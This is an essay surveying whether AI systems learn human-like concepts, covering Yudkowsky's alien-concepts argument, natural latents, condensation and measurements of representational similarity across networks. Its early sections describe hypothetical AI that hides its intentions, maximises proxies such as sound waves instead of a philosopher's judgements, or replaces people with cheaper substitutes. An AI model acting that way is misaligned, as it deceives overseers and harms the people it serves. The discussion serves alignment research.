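Many ontologies can fit the same unlabelled data equally well, but people and machines may still settle on similar concepts, because some ways of dividing up the world make prediction much easier than others. If they do, an AI will have learned most of Z before anyone tries to specify it. Otherwise, specifying the ontology may be the hardest part of alignment.

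### The argument from alien concepts

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In item 33 he wrote that an AI does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought GPT-3, an early large language model, very probably contained nothing that would translate well into human thinking, even if people could see past the numbers inside it.

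Wentworth believes that this claim accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he works out what would follow if it were true. Suppose people build AI agents so powerful that human interests survive only if the agents share them, and suppose that no faithful translation of human concepts fits inside these agents. Then most proposals for making them safe fail:

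- Designers can't give an agent human values, because it can't represent them.
- The agent can't reliably follow instructions, because it can't represent what the words mean.
- Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, fails for the same reason. The exception would be if corrigibility were so natural a concept that even a very alien mind had it, which Wentworth describes as one of Yudkowsky's hopes.
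- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, finds only rough correlations that break down in new situations.
- An agent that wants to keep humans around preserves whatever fits its own concept of "human". If something cheaper than people fits that concept, the agent replaces people with it.

On Yudkowsky's view of AI concepts, disaster follows once an agent optimises hard enough to reach situations where its concepts and ours diverge. Wentworth adds that a clever agent would foresee the conflict and have a reason to hide its intentions. He would find a 99 percent chance of doom reasonable if this view were right, but he gives it a probability of about 10 to 20 percent.

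Wentworth admits to simplifying one step, since a translation would probably exist. It would be very long in the AI's internal language, though, so designers would need great precision to instil it. If a concept takes 20 bits to specify in terms the AI already has, training has to pick one of about a million candidates. If it takes 10,000 bits, there are 2^10,000 candidates, and a vast number of them will match the intended concept on every training example but differ from it elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues used the same growth in length to show how penalizing complexity could select the wrong reporter.

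The argument is the most serious objection to specifying the ontology first because it doesn't depend on human values being complicated. If it is right, even an objective as simple as keeping one particular person alive would fail. Indirect objectives have the same problem, since an AI told to do what people would approve of has to use its own concept of approval.

### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

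A reader asked how a system could deal with people without understanding their concepts. Wentworth answered with a toy example, an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. People appear as patterns in the fields, but the AI never uses the concept of a person. To hold a conversation, it simulates what would happen after each possible sound from its loudspeaker, then makes the sound that leads to the result that best meets its objective. To pass an exam, it predicts which answers the grader will mark as correct, which doesn't require it to represent what the questions mean.

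The reader replied that such an AI could do the translating itself. Asked to improve a company, it could predict what people would say counts as "the company". Another participant answered that this works only while there is a person to predict. If developers train the AI to match a moral philosopher's judgements, it might learn to predict the philosopher's beliefs, or it might instead learn to predict the sound waves in one part of a room or the state of the memory chips that store the philosopher's books. All three give the same answers during training. Once the philosopher leaves the room or someone reuses the memory, the answers differ, and the AI may go on maximising a quantity that has nothing to do with moral philosophy.

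Testing on held-out data would not expose this, because the philosopher was also present when people collected that data. A participant with a background in machine learning found the scenario far-fetched. He expected a model trained on large amounts of English to develop a solid link between its internal concepts and the language. If the link failed on new text, this would be obvious, and the developer would have a financial reason to fix it. This is a good answer for tasks whose results people can check, but it doesn't cover questions that nobody ever answers, such as what the philosopher would have thought of a plan too complicated for any person to follow.

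Nobody could build the quantum-field AI, because any real system has to summarise. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that an exact description of an apple's atoms has about 10^25 degrees of freedom, whereas a handful of variables such as position and momentum are often enough. The toy example shows that an AI could in principle be capable without human concepts, but not which summaries a real system would use. Wentworth said he was playing devil's advocate and did not expect a strong AI to work this way.

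### Electrons, actions and values

Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth's essay with a more moderate claim than the one from 2022. He expects an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with ours when they only serve to predict the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

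Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". How easy a proof is depends on the reader as well as the proof, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. Yudkowsky allows that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart anyway. He thinks that most people overlook how reflective their concepts are, because they treat a concept's boundary as a fact about the environment.

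Yudkowsky regards corrigibility and human values as heavily reflective. Wentworth explained the point about values by noting that much of what people care about is their own experiences, such as delight and pain, and that people usually want some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe involves the robot itself only if the robot is partly blue.

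The line between reflective and non-reflective concepts is not sharp. One participant gave "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of non-reflective concepts. Another objected to "marriage" because, after a couple gets a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may hold that they were never married, while other people hold that they were.

If this graded view is right, designers could obtain much of an AI's ontology with little effort and still lack the variables that matter most to the objective. Yudkowsky also suspects that his disagreement with Wentworth is more about whether training can direct an AI towards a concept it has than about whether the AI has the concept. Wentworth also doubts that training can do this, but hopes that other methods can, such as redirecting an AI's internal search.

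### What an AI needs to know about people

An AI that predicts people well has a reason to represent their values. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant argued that human behaviour and human values both depend on people's internal workings. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so an efficient model should contain those goals as fairly explicit variables. With less confidence, he extended this to what people would value after more reflection. Someone who watches a young cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will care about later. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes.

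He claimed that these values would exist somewhere inside an AI, where researchers could look for them, though he did not think the AI would adopt them as its own.

The main doubt about this argument is whether prediction determines a single set of values. Another participant compared people to a thermostat. One can describe a thermostat as wanting its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at a certain temperature, and its ordinary behaviour fits all three. A critic replied that people differ from thermostats because there are facts about which situations would satisfy a person. Even if such facts exist, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that an AI could predict people well without separating their preferences from their mistakes the way people would.

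Another objection is that an AI sharing none of our concepts could not understand our books or equations, so it would have to rediscover physics for itself. Experiments take time however fast the AI thinks, and it would also be bad at manipulating people it didn't understand. The participant who raised this objection thought people might have decades or centuries to unplug such a system. He expected that an AI with enough of our concepts to use our science could also work out our values.

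This objection is convincing against a completely alien mind, but Yudkowsky's later view is that an AI will share some of our concepts more than others. An AI that shares our concept of an electron can learn from a physics textbook without sharing our concept of a good life. The objection also assumes that an AI has to understand a book to benefit from it. The quantum-field AI could treat the book as another physical object that helps predict what physicists will do.

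### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's alternative is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that many kinds of learner in the same world arrive at much the same high-level concepts. It rests on the observation that most details of one part of the world don't affect distant parts in any predictable way. A mouse running from a cat gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon swamps their effects. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse and would matter to almost any other creature nearby, whatever its goals.

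The hypothesis also requires the useful concepts to be fairly discrete. An observer could track a gear's rotation speed ω, its temperature T, or any of infinitely many mixtures of the two, such as ω²T. If different learners used different mixtures, two of them could both summarize the gear well and still share no concept. Wentworth expects nearly all learners to use ω and T.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite human language as evidence that different minds arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which contain far too little information to pick out one category from all the possible ones. So they must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard the word. Other evidence comes from similarities between trained networks.

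### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one mind's concept must have a translation in another's. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theorem assumes that both models assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and that each model has a latent variable that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. Alice's latent, Λ_A, and Bob's, Λ_B, may otherwise be completely different.

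Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the latent, X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ_A) = P(X₁ | Λ_A) · P(X₂ | Λ_A).
- **Redundancy:** she can work out the latent from either part alone, so Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

If Λ_A is natural, it is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent Bob uses. Once the value of Λ_B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. Each value of Λ_B therefore goes with exactly one value of Λ_A.

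The converse also holds, so only this kind of latent has the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, it gives him no further information about X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

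Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately. Let H(Λ_A | X₁) be the entropy of the latent given the first part, which is the number of bits of uncertainty that remain after seeing it. If this and H(Λ_A | X₂) are both at most ε_red, and mediation by Bob's latent fails by at most ε_med (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

So if the conditions nearly hold, the translation is nearly exact.

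### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the two are equally likely before any flips. Someone flips it 200 times. Let X₁ be the first 100 flips, X₂ the last 100, and Λ the bias.

Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. Redundancy nearly holds. A hundred flips give about 30 heads or about 70, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so an observer can guess 0.7 after more than 50 heads, guess 0.3 after fewer, and pick at random after exactly 50. This guess is wrong about 1.6 times in 100,000. The remaining uncertainty H(Λ | X₁) is about 0.00006 bits, and H(Λ | X₂) is the same.

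The bias carries 1 bit of information. The theorem implies that any latent that explains the connection between the two halves must determine the bias to within about 0.00013 bits. Bob might never think about bias and instead record the number of heads in the first 100 flips. His concept is then easy to translate into Alice's, since more than 50 heads means a bias of 0.7.

A learner could also keep track of the parity of the first ten flips, which is whether the number of heads among them is even or odd. The chance of an even number is ½(1 + 0.4¹⁰), or about 0.50005, under either bias, so the last 100 flips give no information about the parity, and redundancy fails. Mediation fails too, since someone who knows only the parity can still use the first half of the flips to predict the second. If Alice's concept were the parity and Bob's were the bias, Alice could not recover the parity from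 Bob's latent.

The result depends on how one groups the observations. If X₁ and X₂ are single flips, each leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the bias, and the bias is far from natural. Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining observations into large groups for this reason. In one of their examples, the bias can be anything from 0 to 1 and the latent is whether most of 1,000 flips come up heads. The uncertainty is then 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair, so the guarantee is weakest in borderline cases.

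### What the theorem leaves open

Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent is a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either observable alone and that accounts for everything the two have in common. The temperature of a gas comes close, because it can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas and distant portions are otherwise nearly independent, but many things in the world are more loosely related than that.

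The assumption of shared predictions also limits the result. People want advanced AI partly because it will predict some things better than they can, and the theorem doesn't apply where the AI's predictions differ from theirs. Wentworth and Lorell weaken this assumption by requiring agreement only about X₁ and X₂, not about the whole world. An AI and its users might agree about how coins and gases behave and still disagree about medicine.

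A harder problem is that the theorem doesn't limit the length of the translation. The quantum-field AI can satisfy every condition. If its latent is the complete state of the fields, that state could explain how two portions of a gas are related, and temperature is a function of that state. But the function may be extremely complicated. The theorem therefore doesn't resolve the worry about alien concepts, which was that translations would be too long to instil.

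Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another should tend to represent natural latents directly, because a natural latent contains the least information that any mediating latent can. Natural latents also contain as much information as any redundant variable can, so they should suit systems that have to reason reliably when individual inputs are wrong. If these expectations are right, real AIs will have short translations for natural latents. Testing that claim requires experiments because it is about how networks learn.

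### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, is another approach to translation. Demski explains it in an essay, also called *Condensation*, by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk fetches.

Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 50 pages of their own, and both rely on the same 30 pages about differential equations. The table shows how many pages the clerk has to fetch.

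| Notebooks | Fluid mechanics only | Population dynamics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each including the equations | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| One containing everything | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Three, with the equations on their own | 80 | 80 | 130 |

Three notebooks do at least as well as the alternatives for every set of questions. Data compression minimizes only total length, so the single notebook would be good enough for that purpose. Condensation rewards separating out what different answers have in common, as a scientist does when introducing a concept.

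In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables. For any set of questions, the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any of the answers can't be less than the entropy of the answers. This total counts only what more general latents have not already supplied. A condensation is *perfect* when the two amounts are equal for every set of questions. Eisenstat proves that two nearly perfect condensations of the same material approximately correspond. As Kirchner puts the claim in *Elementary condensation* (2026), agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on which concepts are in it.

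The coin fits both theories. Its bias contributes to the answers about both halves, and each half has its own latent for the remaining detail. This arrangement is almost perfect for questions about a whole half, because the clerk fetches only 0.00006 bits more than the answer contains. For a question about a single flip, the clerk fetches 1 bit for the bias and 0.88 bits for the flip, although the answer contains only 1 bit. Condensation is more general because it handles many latents at different levels, whereas the natural latents theorem covers one at a time.

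Demski points out that a perfect condensation may not exist, even approximately. The theory also doesn't account for the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks. As with natural latents, two sets of concepts may therefore correspond even though nobody can compute the translation.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match between latents when they affect clearly different sets of observations. For example, if each observation is the sum of rolls of two biased dice, and each die contributes to many observations, two good condensations should agree on the dice. The correspondence is looser when two people summarise a random walk, such as a simplified share price, and divide its history at different points. A latent in one summary then corresponds to a small group of latents in the other. Eisenstat suspects that ordinary visual scenes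 may also be difficult, because a tree and its branches overlap too much in scale.

Condensation also needs a list of questions first. Demski prefers to treat the material as answers to questions that interest someone, rather than as raw observations. Two minds with different questions could both condense well and arrive at different concepts. An AI that shares our questions about people is likely to share many of our concepts of them, but choosing those questions already depends partly on what we care about.

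### Where agreement might come from

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's research programme in 2023 and found the general idea plausible but thinly supported. The existing theorems concerned infinite systems, several central claims were unproven, and nobody had run major experiments. The definitions also depended on a choice of variables, and the results covered what information an abstraction contains but not how a mind would encode it.

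Wentworth accepted most of this, but replied that physics supplies a choice of variables, because influences are local and nobody would build a variable by mixing the states of five distant patches of space. The critics remained sceptical. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes variables from the whole group. The 2025 theorem improves on the earlier work by covering finite systems and approximate latents. It doesn't settle the other two points, because it assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts, and it doesn't describe how either of them encodes a latent.

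*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) instead attributes shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between the learners. Two systems converge if they have similar sensors, environments, limits and goals, but requiring so many similarities risks making the hypothesis trivial. The essay's main example is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Another player has the same environment, sensors and limits, but its goal is a white rim around a black centre, so it will use "rim" and "centre" instead.

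Wentworth replied in the comments that such differences would falsify his hypothesis if they appeared in capable, general-purpose systems. He expects a narrow system to use only some of the natural concepts and a general one to be able to learn nearly all of them. He also expects differences in sensors to matter less as systems become more capable. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they learned to use both concepts.

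This makes the game a weak counterexample, since each player has a single narrow task. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because whenever minds fail to converge, a defender can say they were not capable enough. The reply leaves out concepts that exist only because someone wants something, such as "top half" in this game. If the starting colours are random and independent, knowing the top half of the grid does not help predict the bottom half, and the grid contains no pattern for a natural latent to capture. Some human concepts may also exist only because of what people want, and better prediction alone would not lead an AI to them.

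*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position by comparing learning to evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because both need to swim fast. Squid also live in the sea, but they have no spine and evolved a different shape. Similarly, learners that face similar data and pressures may arrive at the same concepts, but this may depend on features they happen to share. According to the essay, even aliens would probably have the concepts of arithmetic and solid objects. Image classifiers, however, agree with people about ordinary photographs but can disagree about slightly altered ones, unless their design handles several image scales at once.

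Most evidence for the natural hypothesis also supports the convergent one, which is weaker, but the reverse does not hold. If two networks with similar designs learn similar concepts from the same internet data, this may show only that the networks are alike. One reader replied that the relevant pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal. He thought that if learners had to share more than these pressures, the hypothesis would no longer be strong enough to be interesting.

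### "Human", "harm" and "good"

The table shows how these positions differ in what they imply for three words that an objective is likely to contain. Most entries are inferences, since few of these works discuss all three.

| Position | "Human" | "Harm" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2022 | The AI may preserve cheaper things that fit its own concept | No reliable translation | No reliable translation |
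| Yudkowsky in 2024 | Good overlap for bodies, less for persons | Partial overlap | Least overlap |
| Natural latents | Guaranteed for whatever several parts of a person each reveal | Guaranteed for some injuries | No guarantee |
| Condensation | Shared if the AI needs to answer our questions about people | Depends on the questions | Depends most on the questions |
| *Abstractions are not Natural* | Shared if the AI deals with people as we do | Shared if the AI's goals make harm relevant | Shared if its goals resemble ours |
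| *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* | Likely after training on human data | Likely in ordinary cases | Possible, but may fail under strong optimisation |

"Human" does well on the test for natural latents when it means membership of a species. Almost any tissue sample contains enough DNA to identify the species, and a face, a voice or a skeleton is also enough. But species membership doesn't settle the disputed cases. An embryo is biologically human, and a detailed computer simulation of a person is not, yet people disagree about whether either should count.

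"Harm" is harder because identifying it requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and often with what the person wanted. A broken leg shows up in an X-ray and in the way someone walks, so different observations point to the same injury. But a surgeon's cut looks much the same on the body whether or not the patient consented. An AI that models only bodies has no reason to learn the difference, but one that predicts lawsuits or complaints probably would, because consent strongly affects how people react.

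For "good" to be redundant, the considered judgements of one person or culture would have to predict those of others. They do for gratuitous cruelty, but not for euthanasia or the treatment of animals. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses Claude Opus 3, an older language model that some people believe acquired a fairly general concept of good from its training. If the concept is natural, training a capable learner on human data may bring the learner's concept close to what people mean by goodness. If it is only convergent, the model's judgements may match its users' in almost every case they examine, but diverge when a powerful system optimises for the concept.

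One reader of the essay suggested that the concept of "good" comes from our history as social primates. Human cultures would then share it, but intelligent insects that lived in colonies might not. Another replied that instincts and concepts are separate. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, yet they understand both ideas. Similarly, an AI with no social instincts might understand "good" if the people it learned from mostly meant the same thing by it.

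## Measurements of shared concepts in trained networks

The theorems about natural latents and condensation describe when two minds' concepts must correspond. They don't show how often real networks meet those conditions, or whether the translations between concepts would be short enough to use. Researchers have studied these questions by comparing trained networks with one another and, less often, with people.

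Two networks share *behaviour* if they give the same outputs. They share *geometry* if they place inputs in similar positions relative to one another, so that pictures close together in one network are also close together in the other. They share a *concept* if each contains a quantity that corresponds to the same thing in the world, even in unfamiliar situations. An objective U(Z) requires shared concepts, but most of the measurements are of shared geometry.

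An AI that learned mainly from its own sensors would probably end up with similar concepts if the agreement comes from the structure of the world, but it might not if the agreement comes from human writing and photographs that people chose to take.

### How to compare two networks

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, its activations at some layer. Comparing these lists directly makes no sense, because the numbers mean different things in different networks and the lists often differ in length. Researchers instead compare relations among the inputs. For n inputs, a network f gives an n-by-n table of similarities

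K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two lists point in the same direction. The table has the same size for every network, even if one network reads photographs and another reads their captions.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* uses only the top of each row. For every input i, it takes the k most similar other inputs in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and averages

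|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

over all the inputs. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the whole table. It first subtracts the row and column averages from K and adds back the overall average, which gives K̄. It then computes

CKA = Σ K̄_A(i, j) · K̄_B(i, j) / √(Σ K̄_A(i, j)² · Σ K̄_B(i, j)²),

with each sum over all i and j. Both measures equal 1 for identical networks.

Suppose three networks each place six pictures along a single line. (Real networks use thousands of dimensions, and comparisons usually use angles instead of distances.) In one dimension, CKA is the square of the correlation between the positions two networks give the pictures.

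| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Car | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Bus | 11 | 1 | 14 |
| Rose | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Tulip | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Overlap with A (k = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| CKA with A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in networks A and B, but B swaps the animals with the vehicles, which lowers CKA to 0.25. Network C keeps A's overall order but puts the dog closer to the car than to the cat. Only the cat and the tulip keep their nearest neighbours, so the overlap is 2/6, but CKA stays high.

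Unrelated networks score above zero by chance. Randomly shuffling B's positions would give each picture a 1 in 5 chance of keeping its neighbour, and the average CKA with A would also be 0.2. So B's CKA of 0.25 is barely better than chance.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here, the shadows are photographs and sentences.

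"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. It then compared vision models, which saw only pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which saw only the captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and most of the vision models had learned from images without captions. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models in which items they represented as neighbours.

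The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the two models shared on average about 1.6 of each item's 10 nearest neighbours, compared with the 0.1 expected by chance for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

They expect convergence partly because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Larger networks should also be more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. For an idealised world, they give a mathematical argument. Consider a learner that tries to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Its similarity table approaches

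K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b together. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, then pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do. Both learners therefore arrive at the same table. Colours provide a real example. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive, both from how often colours occur together in photographs and from language models.

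Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and many sentences have no matching picture, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech," an example suggested by one of the paper's reviewers. Huh and colleagues accept that models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. They also acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

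*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem for the family of learners that Klindt and colleagues studied. If two kinds of sensor record the same world, and both learners train on pairs that relate the same states of that world, they learn the same representation up to a rotation. The paper suggests that this result explains why ordinary language models align only partly with vision. Its text encoder, with 109 million parameters, aligned better with vision than language models 660 times larger did. If this explanation is right, agreement depends heavily on the training task, and making models larger is an inefficient way to increase it.

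### Correcting for chance

Larger networks can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. Wider networks have more dimensions, and the CKA of unrelated representations rises roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

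Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, then repeats the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, it sets a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5 percent of the time. A raw score s becomes

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

For example, if the raw score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.35, the calibrated score is 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08.

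Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With greater ability, the models' representations grew more similar in which items were close together but not in how far apart they were, much like networks A and B in the example. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern between language models and video models.

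Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself may have removed the global trend. For unrelated networks, the average CKA is

√(d_A · d_B) / (n − 1),

where d is a network's effective number of dimensions at the chosen layer. With 1,024 inputs, the average is about 0.10 if both networks use 100 dimensions and 0.29 if both use 300. Nearest-neighbour overlap has the same average, k/(n − 1), whatever the dimensions. When researchers calibrate the best match among all layers, the threshold for CKA follows the layers with the most dimensions, even if the best match is somewhere else. The threshold can then grow faster with model size than the score does.

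The table gives the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, using the best match among all layers.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose a layer in advance, the direction of the trend stayed the same after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. However, at the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend was 0.70 in CKA and 0.84 in nearest-neighbour overlap when they clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues did, but −1.00 and −0.92 when they did not. Because this one step of data preparation reversed both trends, I would not base either hypothesis on them.

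### Coarse agreement and fine detail

An item's nearest neighbour in a small collection may not be very similar to it. Among about a thousand pictures, the closest match to a car may be some other vehicle, and a vision model and a language model can both pick it because nothing is closer. Among a million, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car in a different pose.

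*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. When k was kept at 1 percent of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language models was stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

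Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer in a larger collection. This seems compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, since differences in detail would show at shorter distances. In Shi and colleagues' measurements, doubling the collection reduced the overlap by about a third for typical pairs of vision and language models, by about 14 percent for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1 percent for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points.

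Richer captions close only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used Gemini, Google's AI model, to caption a standard set of photographs at various lengths, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also compared how two models ranked the distances between all pairs of items. By this measure, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models, compared with 83 to 92 percent by CKA. Agreement in the ranking was highest with only the three main directions of variation. Adding finer detail lowered it, even though models of the same kind agreed about that detail.

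Researchers also disagree about whether more capable language models still align better with vision. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones didn't continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the result depends on the quality of the captions. With careful human descriptions, the correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66, and 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. With Wikipedia's noisier captions, it was 0.46. Alignment did not significantly predict scores on mathematical problems, which have less to do with what pictures show.

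Herbst and colleagues also found that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, while models of the same kind scored around 0.5. The separately trained models scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match pictures with text. Networks can therefore connect pictures to words well and still overlap less than networks that never learned to connect them. The overlap score does not measure how well anyone could translate a particular concept.

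*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similarity scores don't settle what a representation is about. It draws on the *disjunction problem* in philosophy. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a network is shown a horse and also when it is shown a cow in the dark. The state could mean "horse", in which case it is wrong about the cow, or it could mean "horse or cow in the dark", in which case it is right both times. Two networks that share this state would have the same neighbours under either reading. If an objective refers to horses, the difference matters when cows in the dark are easier for the planner to obtain.

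### Translating without paired examples

If two networks have nearly the same geometry, we should be able to translate between them without knowing which of their representations correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent passages of text. Its method, vec2vec, maps embeddings from one encoder into a shared space, then into another encoder's format. It learns without matched pairs of embeddings. Instead, it is trained to produce translations that look like real embeddings from the target encoder and that return the original when translated back.

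In one test, the method translated embeddings into the format of an encoder called GTR and looked for the correct text among 8,192 candidates.

| Method | Average cosine similarity to the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Optimal transport, which matches the two collections as clouds of points | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
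| Naive baseline | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

Random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. The two methods had similarity scores of 0.70 and 0.80, yet one almost always found the right text and the other almost never did. A translation can therefore have a high similarity score and still be useless.

The result shows shared geometry in unusual detail, and it is the closest this literature comes to finding a translation f without labels. But the encoders all learned from human text, and training and testing used the same collection of questions. Koepke and colleagues point out that the results people cite for this kind of matching come from restricted settings, such as sets of pictures with 100 categories. The method also only translates one machine's code into another's, so people would have to know what one of the codes refers to before they could use it to specify an objective.

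Models of molecules and materials are a better test of whether the agreement between models comes from the world. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares nearly sixty models on five data sets of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters, others as a graph of bonds or as atoms in three-dimensional space. Their representations were strongly aligned, and models that performed better had more similar representations.

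The models share physics, but they learn it from data that people prepared. Four of the five data sets contain the results of quantum-mechanical calculations, so the models could also share the approximations in those calculations. On structures very different from those in training, nearly all the models collapsed onto similar representations that contained little information. Two models can therefore look alike because neither distinguishes much between structures. A planner that searches for new materials would spend much of its time on unfamiliar structures, where this kind of agreement gives no assurance of shared concepts.

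### Different runs, different features

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more direct route to concepts, because they split a network's activations into separate features that people can try to name. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether the method finds the same features each time by training autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random starting weights. For one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only about 30 percent of the features appeared in both runs. An older type of autoencoder produced more consistent features across runs.

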